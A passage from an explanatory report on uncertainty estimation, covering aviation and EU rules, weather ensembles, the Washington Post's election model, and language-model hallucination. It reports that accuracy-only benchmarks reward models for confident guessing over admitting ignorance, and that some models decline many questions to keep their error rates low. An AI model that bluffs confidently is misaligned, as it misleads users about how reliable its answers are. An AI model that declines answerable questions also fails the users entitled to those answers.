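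This approach needs an independent way to recognise a bad answer. Satellite positioning can show that the network has put the runway in the wrong place, but not that it has missed a lorry parked there. Another sensor, such as radar, might find the lorry, or the designers might leave that task to the pilots. A maker could also add an OOD detector as an extra precaution. If the safety calculation didn't rely on the detector, the maker wouldn't have to prove that its miss rate is tiny, but would still have to keep false alarms from distracting the crew.

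EASA encourages adoption by asking developers, in its guidance, to monitor for unfamiliar inputs, but aviation's standard of proof discourages it by making it hard to base a safety claim on the results. The first uses will probably be those where a missed warning has limited consequences because a pilot or a conventional system makes the final decision.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to internal errors, faults and inconsistencies and to those in their surroundings, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.

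The article doesn't mention OOD detection or uncertainty estimates. The closest passage is Recital 75, one of the Act's introductory recitals, which explain the law but don't create duties of their own. It suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it encounters certain anomalies or operates outside predetermined boundaries. An OOD detector could be one such mechanism, but so could a rule that rejects images from an unlisted scanner.

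The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

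As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 15 directly to AI in most medical devices that need an outside assessment. For cars and aircraft, it instead required EU lawmakers to take such requirements into account when they write rules under the existing vehicle and aviation laws. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed treating medical devices the same way. Article 15 gives providers a reason to plan for unfamiliar inputs, but the choice of method will depend largely on technical standards and sector rules. If a list of approved conditions and a fail-safe plan would satisfy those standards and rules, a provider could comply without computing an OOD score.

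## Where has uncertainty estimation become routine?

Weather forecasters use uncertainty estimates every day, and *The Washington Post* has built them into its election-night coverage. Both predict quantities, such as temperatures or votes, and soon find out how wrong their predictions were. Their methods are closely related to deep ensembles and conformal prediction, but neither relies on an OOD detector.

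### Many forecasts instead of one

Small errors in a description of today's weather can grow into large errors in next week's forecast. To estimate this effect, forecasters use an ensemble forecast, running a weather model many times with slightly different starting conditions and small changes to the model. If 40 of 51 runs predict rain in Milan on Thursday, a forecaster can put the chance of rain at about 78%.

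People can act on such a probability without knowing how it was produced. Suppose leaving icy roads untreated costs a town 20 times as much as gritting them, and gritting always works. By the same reasoning as Chow's rule for reviews, the council should grit when the chance of ice exceeds 5%, or when at least three of the 51 runs predict it.

Ensemble weather forecasting is well established. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) marks 20 years of a shared archive that researchers use to compare ensembles from weather centres around the world. One of these centres, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is an intergovernmental organisation that forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

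### How forecasters score an ensemble

An ensemble is useful only if its members differ by the right amount. Over many forecasts, the standard deviation of the members, called the spread, should roughly match the typical error of their average. If the spread is usually 1°C but the average is usually off by 2°C, the ensemble is overconfident.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges accuracy and spread together. For $M$ members $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and an outcome $y$, it is

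$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}|x_m-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{n}|x_m-x_n|,$$

and lower is better. The first part is the members' average distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for disagreement among them. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 21°C. The three ensembles below all have an average of 20°C, but their scores differ.

| Members (°C) | Average distance | Credit for spread | CRPS |
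|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 18, 20, 22 | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 7.00 | 4.44 | 2.56 |

An ensemble forecast with a moderate spread scores better than one that is falsely certain or one whose range is too wide to be useful. One day's score is partly luck, but weather services can average scores over many days. To compare two of its ensembles, ECMWF checked a year of twice-daily forecasts against data that included observations from weather balloons and ground stations. A bank that predicts loan defaults has far fewer outcomes to check its predictions against.

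### Machine-learned ensembles

ECMWF now runs machine-learned forecasts alongside its physics-based ones. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) became operational on 25 February 2025, after testing that began in October 2023, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). That version produced a single forecast, and AIFS ENS, an ensemble of 51 forecasts, followed on 1 July. In its announcement, ECMWF (2025) said that the single forecast was accurate but that users would get much more value from the full range of possible scenarios.

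The ensemble had to be trained differently from the single-forecast model, which learned to minimise squared error. That rewards blurring. If a storm is equally likely to drop 40 mm of rain on one valley or on its neighbour, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20 mm in each, although neither valley will get that. Lang and Magnusson (2025) explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that blurring also makes the members of an ensemble too similar, so its probabilities don't match reality.

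AIFS ENS instead adds random noise inside the network, and each new random seed produces another ensemble member. During training, the network makes two forecasts from the same starting point, and a version of the CRPS scores them as a pair. The network therefore learns how much its forecasts should differ as well as where they should be centred. Each member needs only one pass through the network per time step, whereas diffusion models need many.

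Over the year of comparisons, AIFS ENS predicted upper-air conditions up to 25% better than the physics-based ensemble. It also predicted temperatures near the ground better at every forecast range, but it was worse at predicting wind near the ground and temperatures at one of the highest levels tested.

AIFS ENS is still underconfident for a range of upper-air variables, meaning that its spread is larger than its error. Lang and Magnusson think this is probably because it uses the altered starting conditions of the physics-based ensemble, which makes larger errors. If they are right, these conditions give AIFS ENS a spread suited to a less accurate model. Engineers who replace a model but keep its uncertainty method could easily make the same mistake, and most would find it harder to notice without daily measurements.

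An ensemble's spread also can't reveal a limitation that all its members share. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on parts of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. Both ensembles gave early signs that an extreme event was possible but underestimated the heaviest rain, and AIFS ENS underestimated it more. A likely reason is its coarser grid, with points about 30 km apart instead of 9 km.

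ECMWF announced an upgrade to AIFS in May 2026 that included its first machine-learned forecasts of waves and snow cover, according to Qubit's *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026). It is also working with 17 national weather services on shared methods. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* lists reliable ensembles among the project's aims and notes that the models take little computing power to run.

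### The election-night model

Early results on a US election night can mislead because the places that finish counting first are not typical. *The Washington Post* developed a model to estimate the votes still to come. *Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post* (Bronner, Johri and Bowers, 2020) describes an early version that produced prediction intervals, which they tested on Virginia's 2019 elections. Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020) reports that the newsroom wanted to know whether a race was too close to call and where votes remained, not to declare winners.

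For the 2020 presidential election, the *Post* used conformalised quantile regression. The model uses counties that have finished counting to relate the change in votes since the previous election to features such as age, income and education. From this, it estimates a low and a high value for each unfinished county. It then uses finished counties to correct the width of that range.

Suppose the regression predicts that the Democratic vote in a county will rise by 4% to 12%. The model also makes ranges for 99 counties that have finished counting and that it held back from the regression. It measures how far each result fell outside its range, using negative distances for results inside. For a 90% target, it takes the 90th smallest of these distances. If that is 3 percentage points, the model widens the first county's range by 3 points at each end, to between 1% and 15%. If the distance is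 negative, the range shrinks.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which fails on election night because counties don't report in random order. Small rural counties tend to report before large urban ones, and the east coast before the west. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) simulated this by calibrating on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and predicting the other 1,957. Intervals meant to contain the true change in the Democratic vote in 90% of counties did so in only 74.3% or 78.2%, depending on the type of regression.

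*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) rebuilt the core of the *Post*'s method and tested it on about 3,000 counties, added one at a time in order of time zone. With a fixed error rate, coverage fell sharply whenever a new time zone began. The adaptive method, which widens its intervals after each miss, kept coverage close to 90% throughout. Real counties, however, may report in large batches.

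Both experiments are reconstructions, so they don't show how often the *Post*'s published intervals were wrong. Stanford News' *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* (2021) explains that the developers knew the early counties were unrepresentative. They therefore assumed that similar counties would change in similar ways from 2016, and relied on this assumption less as more results arrived. They also tested the model on every presidential election from 1992 and found that its predictions closely matched the results. In 2020, the model favoured Joe Biden in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania for days before the counts confirmed his wins. Three correct states are encouraging, but they are little evidence of whether 90% intervals are right 90% of the time.

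### From counties to states

Readers care more about who wins a state than about a single county, but adding up the county intervals doesn't give the right interval for the state. If a state has 100 equally large counties and the prediction for each is typically off by 3 percentage points, the statewide error is typically 0.3 points when the county errors are independent, because they mostly cancel, but 3 points when every county is off by the same amount in the same direction.

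In *Election modeling in 2024*, Cherian, Bronner and Candès replace much of their previous election model, which they call unstable. That model assumed that errors followed a bell curve and were equally correlated across counties. The new version refits its predictions on many resampled sets of counties and uses conformal prediction to simulate the errors in places still counting votes. The aim is a statewide interval with roughly 90% coverage. The new version still assumes that the errors left after fitting the model to all the results would be independent from county to county.

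The 2024 version also combines two predictions, one based on how finished counties have shifted and one that extrapolates from a county's partial count. Each gets more weight when its typical error is smaller. If finished counties suggest a Democratic lead of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and the partial count suggests a lead of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1, the combined estimate is

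$$\frac{1^2 \times 4 + 3^2 \times 1}{1^2+3^2} = 1.3 \text{ points}.$$

### Unusual counties

The model also has to handle strange inputs, because vote counts can contain errors, especially early in the night. The documentation for *elex-live-model*, The Washington Post's open-source version, describes simple rules for this. Staff can set limits on how much a county's turnout or margin may change from an earlier election, and the model drops counties outside those limits. They can also exclude counties or states by name and override the model's call in a state.

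These rules resemble the schema checks that production teams use on other models. They are easy to explain, but they could discard a county where voters did change their minds. An OOD detector would have the same problem, and an editor would probably find it harder to check why it rejected a county during a live count.

Another feature tests whether the counties that have reported so far are representative. It gives the model those counties' results from an earlier election and calculates how far off the model's estimate would have been. If the estimate would have missed by six points, staff know to be careful, although a county that was typical in one election can be unusual in the next.

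### What made adoption possible?

The two cases differ more than their success suggests.

| | Weather ensembles | Election-night model |
|---|---|---|
| How soon does the truth arrive? | Within 15 days, for every forecast | Within hours or days, but only after an election |
| Do users already think in probabilities? | Professional forecasters do | Many readers don't |
| Is there a cheap response to doubt? | Often, such as gritting a road or waiting for the next forecast | Yes, waiting before suggesting that someone has won |
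| Does the estimate come with the model? | Not in physics-based ensembles, which need many runs; largely in AIFS ENS | No, it took years of extra work |

Uncertainty estimation can evidently become routine even when it takes considerable computation or effort. Weather centres ran ensembles long before machine learning reduced the computation needed for each member, and the *Post* rebuilt its method between elections. The *Post* also had to present its estimates to readers who were not used to probabilities. Its developers had learned from researchers that people given an average and an uncertainty tend to ignore the uncertainty, so they left out the average and showed the outstanding votes as a band of colour, darkest where the result was most likely.

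Quick feedback helped in both cases, but election forecasters get far less of it. Rosenheck's *A post mortem of our election model* reports that, within days of the 2026 midterms, the Democrats were on track for 260 House seats, one more than the top of the 95% interval in *The Economist*'s separate pre-election forecast. He discusses the model's use of the share of undecided voters, which had mattered little since he built the model in 2017. A sound 95% interval should miss about one time in 20, so a single miss can't show that the interval was too narrow. An election forecaster might need decades of results to settle a question that a weather service could settle within months.

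IDx-DR, the eye-screening product that gives no diagnosis when photographs are too poor, does not fit the pattern. A clinic may not learn for a long time whether a result was right, and its staff need a decision about referral rather than a probability. But they can usually retake a rejected photograph. An easy response is the only one of the four conditions that all three systems clearly meet. Google's trial in Thailand did not meet it, because rejected images led to costly trips. Three systems, all chosen because they reached users, are not enough to prove that an easy response matters most.

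Close contact between researchers and operators may also have helped. ECMWF is both a research institute and a forecasting service. At the *Post*, Lenny Bronner built the 2020 model with John Cherian, a statistics student at Stanford whom he had known as an undergraduate. Emmanuel Candès, who had helped invent conformalised quantile regression at Stanford, worked with them on the 2024 version. Most companies that deploy a classifier have no such contact with the people who develop uncertainty methods.

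## Can language models tell when they do not know?

Unlike a weather forecast, a language model's answer can be about almost anything, and often nobody checks whether it was right. The training data, like CLIP's, also cover so many subjects that it is hard to say which questions are unfamiliar. Researchers have therefore mostly switched from detecting OOD inputs to estimating whether the model's answer is likely to be right.

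### Unfamiliar questions and missing facts

A question can look ordinary even when the model never learned the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible but false output of this kind a hallucination. Questions about birthdays are common, so a detector of unusual inputs would be unlikely to flag this one.

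Unfamiliar questions cause some errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training data and may mislead some models. But it is often hard to tell whether unfamiliarity caused a given error. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, counted correctly. If the two had similar training data, the main problem was probably V3's limited ability to count letters. Models process text in tokens, here D/EEP/SEE/K, which hides the individual letters.

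Language models can also flag unusual records or images for other systems. Xu and Ding (2025) survey this work in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It is a separate subject from whether a model's own answers can be trusted.

### Probabilities and stated confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers therefore get low probabilities even when every token is likely. If each token has a probability of 95%, a five-token answer has a probability of 77% and a 20-token answer has a probability of 36%. Researchers usually correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities.

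Variation in wording is a harder problem. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France would write "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" with 0.2. The entropy over these three answers is 1.03 nats, although all three name the same city.

The simplest alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This takes only a few extra tokens and works with any chatbot. But the model generates the percentage as text, and ordinary training doesn't require it to match how often the model is right. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer beside other possible answers and measures the probability it gives to "True" as the next token.

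### Measuring disagreement about meaning

Asking the same question several times shows whether the answer is stable. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and sort them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each one implies the other, which a second language model can judge. The entropy is then computed over groups instead of wordings:

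$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{M}\ln\frac{n_i}{M},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of answers in group $i$ and $M$ is the total.

One of their examples is a question about which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes said G12D. Suppose seven of ten answers mean G12C, two mean G12D and one means G12V. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}.$$

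When ten answers are grouped by meaning, their entropy is 0 if they all mean the same thing and 2.30 if no two do. Counting each distinct wording separately could give 2.30 even when all ten mean the same thing. A system can refuse to answer, or look the answer up, when the entropy is above a threshold.

This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, and the two performed about equally well. Farquhar and colleagues averaged results over 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biology and arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for P(True).

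For longer texts, researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, then broke these into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They treated a claim as suspect if the answers disagreed. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

Semantic entropy detects only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model has learned a common misconception, the model may repeat it in all ten answers, and the entropy will be zero. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one case, some answers gave a television service's launch date as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

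### Probes, costs and access

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which the model computes the next token, and predicts whether its answer is right. It adds almost no computation to each answer, but training it requires answers already marked right or wrong. In the same tests, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

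| Method | Extra work per answer | What the interface must return | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of one answer | Almost none | Token probabilities | Not reported |
| Entropy over wordings | Ten sampled answers | Token probabilities | 0.691 |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Text | Not reported |
| P(True) | Some alternative answers and one short query | The probability of one token | 0.698 |
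| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers and comparisons between them | Text | 0.790 |
| Probe | A small calculation, after training on labelled answers | Hidden states | 0.687 |

Most of these figures come from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that are now several generations old. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the methods may rank differently on 2026 models. Sampling also now takes more compute with models that reason at length, since ten answers may require ten long chains of reasoning.

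Limited access to models has also restricted the choice of method. When Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, GPT-4's interface returned neither probabilities nor hidden states, so they could use only text-based methods on it. They noted before publication in 2024 that this had changed. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use every method in the table. If it uses a provider's model instead, its options depend on which outputs the provider makes available. These can change between versions, and only the text-based methods are unaffected by such changes.

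### What training does to calibration

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so pretrained models tend to be well calibrated. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often its answers were right, but that they no longer did after reinforcement learning.

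Training that rewards only correct answers can make a language model overconfident. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to answer A and 40% to answer B, and both probabilities are accurate. It will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time if it picks answers at those rates, but 60% of the time if it always picks A. The training therefore pushes the model's probability for A towards 100%, although A is no more likely to be true than before. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human ratings adds to the overconfidence because it rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct.

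Good calibration does not prevent hallucination, however. A pretrained model that knows nothing about someone's birthday can give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is perfectly calibrated, and whichever date it then writes will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result for facts that follow no pattern. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

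where $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. The share of things seen only once matters because it estimates how much of what comes next will be new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That is roughly correct for very large datasets. With 364 wrong dates for each birthday, no miscalibration and 100 million training examples, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18%. With a million examples, the minimum is only 8%.

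The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in finished products. A model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and later training can make a model abstain more often. That training must change the probabilities that pretraining produced, so a model that abstains well will probably lose some of this kind of calibration. This calibration is separate from the accuracy of the confidence the model states to users.

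### Why guessing pays

Models still guess, although later training could teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. A benchmark that counts only correct answers gives the second model the higher score, 64 to 60, although it gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rate an admission of ignorance below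 a passable answer that contains errors.

They propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. With a one-point penalty, the guesser's score falls to 28 and its rival's stays at 60.

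*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, added an experiment that applied a basic hallucination check to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers. The wrong-answer shares were calculated from the published scores.

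| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for all four models. It also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, all four scored higher with the check than without it.

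When the questions stated the scoring rule, the checked versions scored higher at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining made no sense at zero penalty, so the researchers replaced the check there with a prompt that chose the better of two answers. The improvement at zero is therefore evidence that a second attempt helps, but it provides little evidence about abstention.

### Objections to blaming the tests

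The same experiment suggests that better incentives may not be enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points stated in the question, all four models scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but a model can follow the rule only if it has a reasonable estimate of its chance of being right.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, calls benchmark reform "necessary, not sufficient". He argues that a model may fail to abstain because it lacks the ability, because its developer's policy discourages it, or because no algorithm can settle the problem. On the last point he cites a theorem that any system that reasons consistently but has no implicit way to say "I don't know" must hallucinate infinitely often on broad classes of problems. New scoring rules could change a developer's policy, but they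 wouldn't by themselves give a model the ability to abstain.

Real users also rarely say how much an error would matter to them, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A mistaken acronym usually matters less than a mistaken weight limit for a lift, and a model that abstains well when a question states the penalty may not judge the stakes well when the question leaves it out. The experiment shows that accuracy scores would reward developers for training models to guess, but not that leaderboards caused them to do so.

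Changing the reward during training seems to work, at least on a research scale. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some reward for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the balance between reducing wrong answers and preserving performance, so a developer could in principle set it according to how harmful errors would be.

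### How overconfident are the models of 2026?

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, requires models to give a confidence figure with each answer. Its leaderboard reports a calibration error that resembles ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists these leaderboard results as of May 2026.

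| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |

A calibration error of 51 is very large. A model that always claimed 97% confidence but was right 46% of the time would have that error. By late November, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the most accurate entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39.

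Calibration errors have fallen since the exam first appeared, when they were above 80 and accuracy was below 10%, but this may be weak evidence of better self-knowledge because higher accuracy alone can lower the error. A model that always claims 95% confidence has an error of 90 points when it is right 5% of the time and 49 points when it is right 46% of the time. It is better to compare models of equal accuracy. The second entry on the November leaderboard was right 46.5% of the time, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error was 20, compared with 51 for Gemini. Good calibration on hard questions therefore seems to depend on more than general ability.

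The exam probably exaggerates how overconfident models are in everyday use, because it includes only questions that several earlier models had failed. Scale Labs stresses the importance of calibration but ranks the models by accuracy. Its entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, marked as new, had no calibration figure.

### Tests that penalise wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, scores models as Kalai and colleagues recommend, with a one-point penalty for errors and none for abstaining. A net score of 100 means every answer was right, and 0 means right and wrong answers were equally common. Its design paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that benchmarks need to measure calibration and abstention as well as correctness.

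When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores, because v1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, and this lowered most models' scores.

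Ranking the models by accuracy alone changes the order and puts Fable 5.1 first, at 68%. Its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 10% or so. Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. If the penalty for a wrong answer were three points instead of one, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2, assuming neither model changed its behaviour.

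Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partially. The rate was 11% for Carbon and works out to roughly 69% for Fable. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but it was not among the top three on net score, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. A low hallucination rate may only mean that a model declines many questions.

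Developers also publish some abstention results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's tests and risks, includes SimpleQA figures, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reproduces them.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The older o4-mini was two points more accurate than the newer model but made almost three times as many errors. Even the newer model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. With a one-point penalty for each error, it would score −4 and o4-mini would score −51, while a model that answered no questions would score 0.

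In an earlier comparison, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* found that o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before answering, abstained more often than two GPT-4o models. It suggested that reasoning may help a model recognise what it doesn't know. But o4-mini, which also reasons before answering, abstained on only 1% of the questions. Even if reasoning helps, developers apparently also have to train models to abstain.

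### Doubt over many steps

When a language model acts as an agent, its errors accumulate. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to rebook a cancelled trip and has a 98% chance of getting each one right. If errors are independent and it never corrects them, it will complete the task correctly only 67% of the time. Agents can sometimes notice a failed step and try again, which improves the odds. But a wrong travel date at step 2 can make every later step wrong, even though each looks sensible given the ones before it.

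*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* identifies four unsolved problems: the choice of estimator, the different kinds of sources that uncertainty comes from, the way uncertainty changes during an interaction, and the shortage of sufficiently detailed benchmarks. For example, a benchmark that records only whether an agent rebooked a trip can't show whether the agent became uncertain at the right step. The paper analyses these problems using τ²-bench, a simulation of technical support in which the agent and the customer both have to act.

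Agents can also try to reduce their uncertainty. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Portland on Friday, which could mean Portland in Oregon or in Maine. The ambiguity is irreducible, and therefore aleatoric, if the model must reply at once, but it is reducible if the model can ask which city the user means. Conversely, uncertainty about a missing fact can look reducible but turn out to be irreducible when the model searches for the fact and doesn't find it. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not suit conversations, though they accept that it remains useful elsewhere.

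They would rather researchers work on detecting what a user has left out, asking useful follow-up questions, and explaining doubt in words. For example, an agent could tell a traveller that there are two Portlands and that knowing the departure city would help it choose, which is more useful than saying it is "70% confident".

Semantic entropy can't make this distinction. If seven of ten sampled plans assume Oregon, two assume Maine and one has the agent ask the user, the entropy is 0.80 nats, the same as for the sotorasib question. Yet the agent should ask the user which Portland they mean but look up the drug. If all ten plans assumed Oregon, the entropy would be zero even though the request would be just as ambiguous.

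Asking the user also has drawbacks. If a wrong step is 100 times as bad as a question, an agent following Chow's rule asks whenever its confidence is below 99%. The agent that is 98% sure of each step would therefore ask at all 20 steps of rebooking a trip. Each question is worth asking on its own, but most travellers would probably give up before the end or start answering carelessly. Sampling ten options at each step would avoid bothering the user, but it would take 200 generations, and the agent could compare only proposed actions, since it can't send an email ten times and compare the results.

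### What runs in products

Training the model itself to abstain is the approach most clearly in use, as OpenAI's figures show. In the published guidelines for its models, OpenAI also says that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Many chatbots can also search the web, which reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing.

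There is much less evidence that separate detectors are used in practice. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as readily usable as a safety gate in clinical work, but this is a recommendation, not a report of hospital use. Developers disclose little about the checks that run alongside their models, so it is unclear whether any major chatbot computes semantic entropy or reads a probe before it answers.

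A company that builds on a rented model can add a text-based check without the provider's help. On SimpleQA, the two-answer check cut wrong answers by about a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two thirds for the other three models. The check takes three calls to the model instead of one, and the product will sometimes decline a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.
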